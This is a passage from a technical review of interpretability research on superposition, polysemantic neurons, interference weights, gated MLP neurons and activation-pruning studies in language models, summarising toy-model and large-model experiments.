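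The threshold of 3 holds for this squared model with independent features, not for networks in general. Scherlis and colleagues also found a different geometry, in which the features form one large, loosely ordered group instead of many small shapes.

### Features that occur together

Features in real data are rarely independent. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had room. With less room it put them side by side, and with less still it used a single direction to represent their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

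In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on features with correlations from real text. Each feature records whether one of 10,000 common words appears in a Wikipedia passage. They used 1.6 million passages and found that interference between related words often improved the reconstruction.

For example, the network hardly reconstructed the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, R² for the word was above 0.5 because the surrounding words raised its output value. This context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept its output value low.

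Correlations can also explain some shapes that researchers have found in language models. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the network arranged the twelve months in a circle. The months' directions overlapped, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. But circles can have other causes. Prieto and colleagues also found one in a network trained to add numbers on a clock face, where no two numbers were correlated. That network represented the sine and cosine of an angle because the calculation required them.

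Networks rely more on helpful interference when dimensions are scarce, or when training uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. If a few patterns account for most of the variation in the data, a network can rebuild the data with a total squared weight of about m, whereas giving every feature a direction of length 1 and using the ReLU to remove the interference takes a total of about n. In the text experiment, words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions and less so at 800, but adding weight decay brought the clusters back at 800.

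Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues don't have a general rule for which mechanism will dominate.

### Mixed neurons by accident

The hidden layer in these autoencoders has no special coordinates, so studying it reveals little about individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, polysemantic neurons appeared, at first alongside neurons that still represented a single feature.

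Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The random weights at the start of training may favour the same neuron for two features, and training can then strengthen the overlap. Shi and colleagues note that noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, can preserve the overlap.

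Features often share a neuron by chance, even in a wide layer. If 100 features each picked one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. Sharing does little harm if the two features push the neuron in opposite directions and never occur together, because a ReLU readout can still separate them.

One way to tell whether features share neurons because there are too few neurons or by accident is to count the features. If a specified readout recovers more than m features from m neurons, some features must share neurons. Counting requires knowing what the features are, which is easy in a toy model but hard in a language model.

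Comparing training runs is a less conclusive way to tell accidental groupings from those caused by a shortage of dimensions, because groupings can vary between runs even when dimensions are scarce. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between features across ten runs, using networks with three times as many features as dimensions. The correlation between runs was only about 0.17 when the features were uncorrelated, but 0.80 to 0.92 when they were all correlated with one another.

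A better test is to change the starting weights while keeping the data and the width the same. If a different start gives more single-feature neurons without increasing loss, the extra mixing was avoidable. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), starting with negative biases did this, even in some networks with fewer neurons than features. But when features greatly outnumbered neurons, networks with more mixing performed better, as the shortage explanation predicts.

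### Compressing a layer of a language model

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested how compression affects features that a model has learned from text. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, only eight of which were active on any token. Most of the neurons were easy to interpret. When another language model described what activated a neuron and used that description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, it was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

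They then trained a second MLP layer, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active, to reproduce the output of one of the sparse layers. The new layer was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, and its neurons were polysemantic. One combined four unrelated neurons from the original layer, which were neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

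When a given neuron in the original layer was active, about 20 neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity in the compressed layer. About 150 original neurons accounted for 80 percent of each compressed neuron's associations. This second figure adds little to the first, since 8,192 neurons spread over 20 each must average 160 per compressed neuron. The weights are more informative. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the original neurons' weight vectors according to these associations, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the compressed neuron's actual weights, versus 0.15 in a shuffled comparison.

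This is good evidence that compression can combine clean neurons into mixed ones, but the experiment reduced the number of neurons and removed the limit on activity at the same time. The limit seems to matter a great deal. In a separate comparison, a model with all 8,192 neurons per layer but no limit scored only 67 percent on the interpretability test, so extra width alone did not produce clean neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also did not test whether a fixed readout could recover all 8,192 original activations from the compressed layer, which would be more direct evidence of superposition.

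### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that interference between features is an important reason for this. They used a version of the 2022 toy model in which some features are much more frequent than others, with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^α.

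Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay left only the most frequent features represented, so the loss came from the features that dropped out. This loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1) when α was above 1. Reversing the weight decay, so that it pushed every direction towards length 1, kept all the features but made them overlap, so the loss came from interference. Squared overlaps are typically about 1/m, and the loss also fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the frequencies were very uneven, it fell faster, approximately as 1/m^(2(α−1)).

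Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They estimated that the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

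Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so an explanation based on dropped features predicts an exponent near zero. Within this toy model, the fits clearly favour interference. The overlap measurement is weaker evidence, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens are also only one kind of feature, and the unembedding is only one part of the network. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

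Another difficulty is that larger language models usually have more layers as well as more dimensions. Liu and colleagues expect the loss due to limited depth to fall at a similar rate to the loss due to limited width, but did not derive that rate. For *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 152 different shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, to examine the trade-off between depth and width. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, so for a given size, a wider model must have fewer layers. In their fit, the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the number of parameters, which implies the best width grew only as about the 0.27 power. If interference from limited width were the only source of loss that depended on size, the best models would have as few layers as possible.

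## How a network computes with features that overlap

Storing a feature only requires keeping its value readable, while computing means producing a new feature from stored ones, such as "French text about a dog" from "French" and "mentions a dog". A layer that computes has to control interference both when its neurons read the stored features and when they add their results to the residual stream.

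One of the simplest computations is the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Two neurons can compute the absolute value of a feature x. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the two. If every feature has its own pair of neurons, n features need 2n neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with fewer than n neurons to output the absolute values of n sparse features. The network shared neurons among features, and several neurons jointly computed each output.

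Sharing neurons caused errors, and Shi and colleagues describe an asymmetric way in which the network removed them. Suppose x₁ activates a neuron that wrongly raises the output for |x₂| by 0.5. If x₁ also activates a neuron that lowers this output by 0.8, the total is −0.3, and a final ReLU turns it into zero. Any reduction of at least 0.5 would have the same effect, so the correction doesn't have to be exact.

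Errors can also grow from layer to layer. For features that are 0 or 1, a neuron can compute "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1). If interference turns x = 1 into 1.2 and y = 0 into 0.2, the neuron outputs 0.4 instead of 0. Suppose a neuron in the next layer combines this 0.4 in the same way with a feature that interference has raised from 1 to 1.4. It outputs 0.8 instead of 0, so an absent feature looks present.

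Rounding prevents this if the errors are small. For example, ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5) turns every z below 0.25 into 0 and every z above 0.75 into 1. Rounding each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which would remove the benefit of sharing neurons. Designed networks instead use codes in which each neuron's value should be a small whole number, and they round that value. The 2024 constructions by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, add a rounding layer after each computing layer, doubling the network's depth.

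### Why computing takes more width than storing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on how many functions a network with m neurons per layer can compute. In the paper's main task, each input feature is 0 or 1, and at most two are active at once. The network's weights encode an ordered list of n pairs of input features, and the network must output, for each pair, whether both features are active. The same architecture must work for every possible list, with different weights for each.

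If at most a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer can store n features in about log n dimensions. To compute n features, a network needs at least about √(n log n) neurons, so m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. Doubling the width therefore squares the number of features a layer can store but increases the number the network can compute by less than a factor of four.

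The gap exists because activations and weights have to carry different amounts of information. An activation vector only has to indicate which features are active. For two out of 16,384, that takes 27 bits. The weights have to specify which pair belongs to which output. Even if the n pairs are fixed, they can come in n! different orders, and each order needs different weights. Specifying one takes

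log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

bits, or about 206,000 for 16,384 outputs. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, has only some multiple of m² bits available, which gives the limit. The argument uses nothing else about the network, so a different activation function could not get around it.

The limit still holds if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the inputs where a listed pair is present. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven limit is weaker, but the weights still need a number of bits at least proportional to n, provided the list contains at most half of all possible pairs.

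Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, with about √n log n neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. It makes no errors, so such networks can be chained to any depth. Where each input appears in only a few pairs, the design gives every output its own random set of neurons. Each input in the pair adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so the neurons output 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap, and a neuron that belongs to two sets can fire wrongly when one input from each pair is present. Averaging over a set shrinks these errors, and a threshold removes them. In later work with Dan Alistarh, Adler and Shavit found the same arrangement in small networks trained by gradient descent.

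The design needs a much wider layer when more features are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ times a logarithm, and for k = 10 the factor k2ᵏ alone is 10,240. A more efficient design may exist, but this one is not a realistic model of a layer with dozens of active features.

A particular task can also need far less width than the limit for the whole family. Hänni and colleagues studied a layer that computes, for every pair of d inputs, whether both are present, which makes about d²/2 outputs. They showed that a width of about √d, times logarithmic factors, is enough when the number of active inputs is fixed, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are present, and the readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both members. The weights don't have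 to encode which pairs matter, because the layer computes all of them.

This construction makes evidence from probes harder to interpret. Hänni and colleagues found that suitable random, untrained layers make every pairwise combination of features readable. So a probe that finds "French and about a dog" in a language model's neurons doesn't show that training produced this combination, or that later layers use it.

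### The dispute over compressed computation

A network can compute more functions than it has neurons, but training may not find such a solution. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a small test in which a network had to compute ReLU for each of 100 sparse features using only 50 neurons. The network's loss was lower than it would have been if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others, so it appeared to compute more than 50.

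*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced this advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun and colleagues had given the features random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried the features past the neurons to the output. Each feature therefore leaked a little into the outputs for others. This made the task equivalent to computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks, and the neurons could lower the loss by approximating Mx.

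The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M, and also when they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. They ran each setting only once and did not fully explain how the network used the leaks, but the disappearance is strong evidence that the original network didn't work the way it seemed to.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network still learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50 with the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error. One error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of size 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power, which therefore penalizes ignoring a feature much more heavily.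 Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

The trained network gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature has a weight of about 0.34 to the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 to the others. If the feature is 1, the neurons in its codeword output about 0.34 and the others output zero. If it is −1, the neurons in its codeword output zero and the others output about 0.02. The neurons compute ReLU in this way, and a linear decoder that closely matches a scaled inverse of the input weights identifies the active codeword.

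To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword. The largest output was then always the second feature's. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight inside a codeword, one outside it, and the scale of the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features. Hand-designed codewords with small overlaps did equally well. The exact variation among the weights is still partly unexplained.

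This is a convincing example of a trained network that computes more functions than it has neurons, though only approximately. Its outputs are on average about 0.81 times as large as they should be, which limits leakage into inactive features. On average only two features are active, and the network has one layer, so errors can't accumulate across layers. The choice of loss also clearly matters, and language models train on neither of these two losses.

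### Interference weights

Interference also affects the connections between units. Suppose one neuron adds its output along v, and a later neuron reads the stream with input weights u. The direct connection between them has strength u · v, which researchers call a virtual weight. A network with many more units than dimensions cannot set all these dot products independently, so creating a useful connection can also create useless ones. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), a note from Anthropic, examined these useless connections in the 2022 autoencoder, where the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW.

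In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The model has 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network of 4,096 latents trained to reproduce the layer's output. Then they calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. The model's 2.9 million parameters produced about 331 million virtual weights.

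In their main example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. To raise the scores of likely endings such as "T" and "E", the model moves the residual stream along their output directions, which also raises the score of any other token whose output direction overlaps with the combined movement. The connection from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the MLP layer, so transcoder errors cannot explain it.

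Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss after removing the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimated it as

½ E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists what the weight adds to each token's score, the variance weights tokens by their predicted probabilities p, and E averages over the text. If a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token, this comes to 0.125 where the token has a probability of one half, but only about 0.0000005 where it has a probability of one in a million. That is why a large weight can be ineffective. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN", and it is harmful.

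The size of a virtual weight was an unreliable guide to its importance. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand. For one that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. For a third, which fires on newlines in code, the largest positive inputs came from token positions, but a nearly equal and opposite contribution through attention cancelled them.

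Effectiveness was a better guide. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the ranking.

Removing interference still left a model too complex to read. In a random sample of virtual weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would require 2.4 percent of the virtual weights. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units, and that units such as languages or parts of speech would need fewer connections.

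The scores identify weights by their effects, which doesn't quite show that a narrow stream caused them. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. A more direct test would be to train the same model with a wider stream and check whether the harmful weights become rarer.

### Do MLP neurons share features too?

In November 2026, Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argued that transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among the neurons of an MLP layer. The argument concerns well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress anything. It has four premises:

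- superposition everywhere would cause too much noise;
- the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do;
- correcting the errors would probably cost more than it is worth;
- a method that splits a model's weights into parts, called VPD, found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The toy results only partly fit the premise about noise. Training the 50-neuron network produced shared neurons with tolerable noise, but this required an unusual loss, very sparse inputs and weakened outputs. Training with squared error produced no shared neurons. Adler and Shavit's designed networks remove noise completely, but the width they need rises steeply with the number of active features.

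Linsefors has a stronger case about where compression is needed. The stream is narrower than a single MLP layer, yet it has to carry the output of every layer so far. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a visible side effect of this bottleneck. But even if the stream needs compression more, the MLP layers may need it too. With a stream of 1,024 dimensions, an MLP layer typically has 4,096 neurons and about 8.4 million weights. By Adler and Shavit's count, the number of weights, rather than neurons, limits how many functions a network can compute. A layer with only one function per neuron might therefore leave much of its capacity unused.

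Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed models' activations in various directions and measured the response. If a model suppresses small errors on individual features, a push along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally long push spread over many. They modelled the response with an Lᵖ norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the push's components along the features. If the feature directions are perpendicular and p = 2, only the length of the push matters. With p = 4, a push spread evenly over 100 features counts for about a third as much as one along a single feature.

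The fitted p was above 2 for three kinds of candidate direction, including those of sparse autoencoder latents. For directions based on contrasts, the result held in six language models. This is the best available reply to the premise about error correction, because it suggests that some correction is worthwhile in these models. But it doesn't show that MLP neurons are in superposition, because neurons that each represent one feature could also reduce noise from overlapping features in the residual stream.

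The VPD count is direct evidence from a trained model, but it depends on VPD finding every part. If VPD misses some parts or merges several into one, the true number could exceed the number of neurons. Testing VPD on networks with a known solution could show how often this happens, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test methods like VPD on their 50-neuron network.

Korznikov and colleagues found mixed neurons in their compressed layer, which is evidence against Linsefors's conclusion. But they trained that layer to imitate a wider one, and a model trained with narrow layers from the start might have learned different features.

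Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, which is another difficulty that Linsefors addresses. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed MLP layers that store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. At one bit per parameter, the 8.4 million weights in the example above could hold over 400,000 facts, about a hundred per neuron.

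Features might overlap even when no neuron has several unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model could therefore store many facts as different combinations of the same meaningful neurons. Whether that is superposition depends partly on what counts as a feature. If each fact is a feature, the layer has far more features than neurons and their directions overlap. But each neuron might represent just one feature if the features are the concepts that the facts share.

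## How a neuron fires on some tokens and stays silent on others

An MLP neuron has the same weights for every token, so whether it fires depends on the token's normalised residual vector, x. The simplest case is a ReLU neuron with input weights u and bias b, whose activation ReLU(u · x + b) is zero unless u · x exceeds −b. Because normalisation fixes the length of x, u · x depends only on the angle between x and u. The neuron fires when this angle is below a limit set by the bias. The limit is 90 degrees when b = 0 and shrinks as b becomes more negative.

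If x is a sum of features, each feature adds some amount to u · x. Suppose "French" adds 3 and "mentions a dog" adds 2. With b = −4, French alone gives −1, a dog alone gives −2, and both together give 1, so the neuron fires only on French text that mentions a dog. Interference from other features doesn't change this if it adds or subtracts less than 1. With b = −1, the same neuron would fire on either feature, with an activation of 2 for French, 1 for a dog and 4 for both.

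ReLU also discards how far below the threshold a token falls. Most current models use smoother functions that keep some of this information. One of them is

SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For large positive z, SiLU(z) is almost equal to z. As z decreases below zero, SiLU(z) falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.3, then rises back towards zero. SiLU(−3) is about −0.14 and SiLU(−10) is about −0.0005.

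### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has two input vectors, called gate and up, and multiplies their readings:

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

Noam Shazeer introduced several gated layers into transformers in 2020. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), two of them, SwiGLU (which uses SiLU) and GEGLU (which uses GELU), performed better than ordinary ReLU or GELU layers, and PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later used SwiGLU.

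The gate is open when gate · x is positive and closed when it is negative. The two readings have four possible sign combinations:

| gate · x | up · x | SiLU(gate · x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.3 |

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have a large negative activation. When it does, it adds a negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, lowering whatever its positive activations raise. The two signs of a neuron's activation are called its poles.

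A closed gate lets through at most 0.28 times the up reading, so large activations usually require an open gate. But the activation is exactly zero only if one of the two readings is zero or the result is too small for the computer to represent. "Silent" is therefore a weaker claim about a gated neuron than about a ReLU neuron, whose activation is exactly zero whenever its input is negative.

Each pole responds most strongly to its own direction. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(gate · x) is close to gate · x, so the activation is roughly the product of the two readings. That product can be written as

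¼[((gate + up) · x)² − ((gate − up) · x)²]

With readings of 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6, close to the exact value of 5.7. The positive pole is strongest when x points along gate + up, and the negative pole when x points along gate − up. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) observe in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are nearly at right angles in trained models, so they count each neuron as two units.

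One gated neuron can therefore respond to two unrelated patterns, much as "French" and "mentions a dog" shared one dimension earlier. The patterns can also collide in the same way. If French adds 2 to the up reading and mentioning a dog subtracts 2, the up reading for French text that mentions a dog is zero, and so is the activation.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that works through its negative pole. When its gate is open, its activations are always negative, and they raise the score of "John". This happens for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

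### What small and negative values contribute

Researchers often study a neuron by listing the texts on which its activation is highest, but for gated neurons this can miss a great deal. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded the activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens, keeping the four sign combinations separate. They looked closely at a neuron in the last layer whose output vector raises the score of "again".

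On 68 percent of tokens, this neuron's gate was open and its up reading was negative, so it lowered the score of "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next token was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17 percent of tokens, both readings were negative, which made the activation positive. In the strongest of those cases, "again" was often the correct next token or a plausible one, for instance after "once".

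The weights help to explain this. The gate and up vectors both point away from "again", so both readings are negative when the residual stream already points towards it, and the neuron then makes "again" even more likely. These activations never exceeded 1.58, and because the gate was closed, even that required an up reading of about −5.7 or lower. Activations reached 3.48 when both readings were positive, but Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in the text for those cases. A list of the neuron's highest activations would have shown only the cases in which they found no pattern.

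This is one neuron, picked as an illustration. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested more broadly whether models use the region below zero. They measured the input to the activation function, which in a gated neuron is the gate reading. In each layer, they selected the neurons whose readings over many tokens were furthest from a bell curve. They then set every negative reading in those neurons to zero, which removes exactly the small values that SiLU lets through and ReLU would not.

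Doing this to 2 percent of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, doubling the perplexity took 5 percent of neurons. Doing the same to random sets of neurons of equal size had much smaller effects.

The changes mainly impaired the models' grammar. Kong and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. Changing the selected neurons, 1 percent of the total, sharply reduced accuracy. As a control, they changed the neurons with the most bell-shaped readings until perplexity rose by the same amount, which took between 20 and 50 percent of all neurons. This left grammar largely intact. The control did more harm on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge. In Llama, it raised the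 average error by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the selected neurons.

A neuron in Pythia 1.4B suggests how this works. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens with similar input vectors but very different readings, and found pairs such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both readings were negative, but one was much lower. GELU maps the lower reading to almost zero and the other to a slightly negative value, so the neuron's output still differs between the two tokens, whereas a ReLU would output zero for both.

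This is strong evidence that models use small values in some neurons, but not that they do so in most, because Kong and colleagues chose neurons with unusual readings and random neurons mattered far less. In the gated models, the experiment also tests closed gates rather than the negative pole, since a closed gate can produce an activation of either sign.

### Sparsity without zeros

Researchers can measure the sparsity of a ReLU layer by counting zero activations. In a gated layer, they have to set small activations to zero and check how much the model's performance drops. A sparse autoencoder is designed to limit how many latents are active, but ordinary training places no such limit on neurons.

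Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept just enough of the largest activations on each token for their absolute values to add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept at least 99 percent of its accuracy. This share tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. It also varied considerably between tasks, so no single figure describes how sparse a model is.

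More severe pruning can do a lot of damage. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations in Gemma 3 4B, the layer's output was further from the original than a constant average would have been, and the model's predictions changed substantially. After they trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those obtained with transcoders, though the layer's output still differed more. The weak activations matter together, but a fixed linear correction can make up for much of their effect on predictions.

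### Routers add a second stage of selection

Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which replaces an MLP layer with many smaller ones called experts. A router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector and sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum of those experts' outputs. Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token.

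An expert neuron can fire only if the router sends the token to its expert and the neuron's own readings are large enough. If the router sends the token to other experts, the model never computes the neuron's activation, so the neuron contributes exactly zero, even if the token would have activated it strongly.

The router can make a neuron look more specific than its weights are. Suppose a neuron responds to past-tense verbs in any language, but the router sends its expert only French text. In the model's recorded activations, it would look like a neuron for French past-tense verbs. That description is accurate for the neuron's behavior in the model, but the restriction to French comes from the router.

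Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared experts with ordinary MLP layers by training probes on small sets of neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as routers used a smaller fraction of the experts. This could be because training produces more specific neurons when each expert handles fewer kinds of token, or because the router has already sorted the tokens.

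### Removing 92 percent of activations

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report a pruning experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. In each layer, the experts that process a given token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

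They also found that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes of their own activations, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, so a given neuron matters on few tokens. This kind of sparsity doesn't follow from the pruning experiment, which shows that few neurons matter on a given token. If the same 320 neurons were the strongest on every token, pruning the rest would be just as harmless, but those 320 would not be selective.

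Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the pruning test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they had no router, and six used a mixture of experts. The study let each model's loss rise by at most 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token, counted across all layers, still rose about 20-fold.

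| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models are sparser in relative terms, but they have more activity to explain on each token. The fixed percentage may exaggerate this increase somewhat. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 percent allows them a smaller absolute rise in loss. The allowed rise is 0.087 for a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a loss of 2.

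Goodfire's figure of 92.2 percent also leaves out the shared expert, which the experiment did not prune. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18 percent of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking the shared and routed neurons together reduced the share needed to stay within the same limit on loss to 12 percent. That is still well below the shares in the Gemma 3 models, but the comparison is uneven because the router in a mixture-of-experts layer has already excluded most of the neurons before any are counted.

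Routing also affects how selective the neurons appear. inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a method that groups similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over to Goodfire's model.

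### Why sparse firing does not imply a single meaning

The pruning tests provide good evidence that models can predict ordinary text almost as well without most of their weaker activations. They are weaker evidence about unusual text, because a model could lose a rarely needed ability with hardly any effect on average loss. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, which makes the choice of test prompts important. Szatkowski and colleagues also found differences between tasks, which is a further reason to measure more than average loss.

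The tests also don't examine what a neuron's strong activations have in common. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire strongly on the 2 percent of tokens that are in French text and on another 1 percent that mention dogs. Pruning could set its activation to zero on the remaining 97 percent without any harm, yet the neuron would still respond to two unrelated things. The toy models make such a neuron quite plausible, because features can share a neuron with little interference when each is rare. Sparse firing is therefore compatible with both single-meaning neurons and superposition.

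Tigges and colleagues argue that most neurons have one dominant role or a small number of roles, not that every neuron means one thing. They base this on separate experiments with circuits and with written descriptions of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that preceded Goodfire's experiment, Cammarata's estimate of the share of poles with one main job changes as weaker activations are included.

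## Whether a single neuron stands for one thing

Early interpretability researchers studied neural networks one neuron at a time. By 2023, most researchers had given up on this approach because too many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who had helped produce some of the evidence against it, argued in October 2026 that the field had misinterpreted that evidence.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

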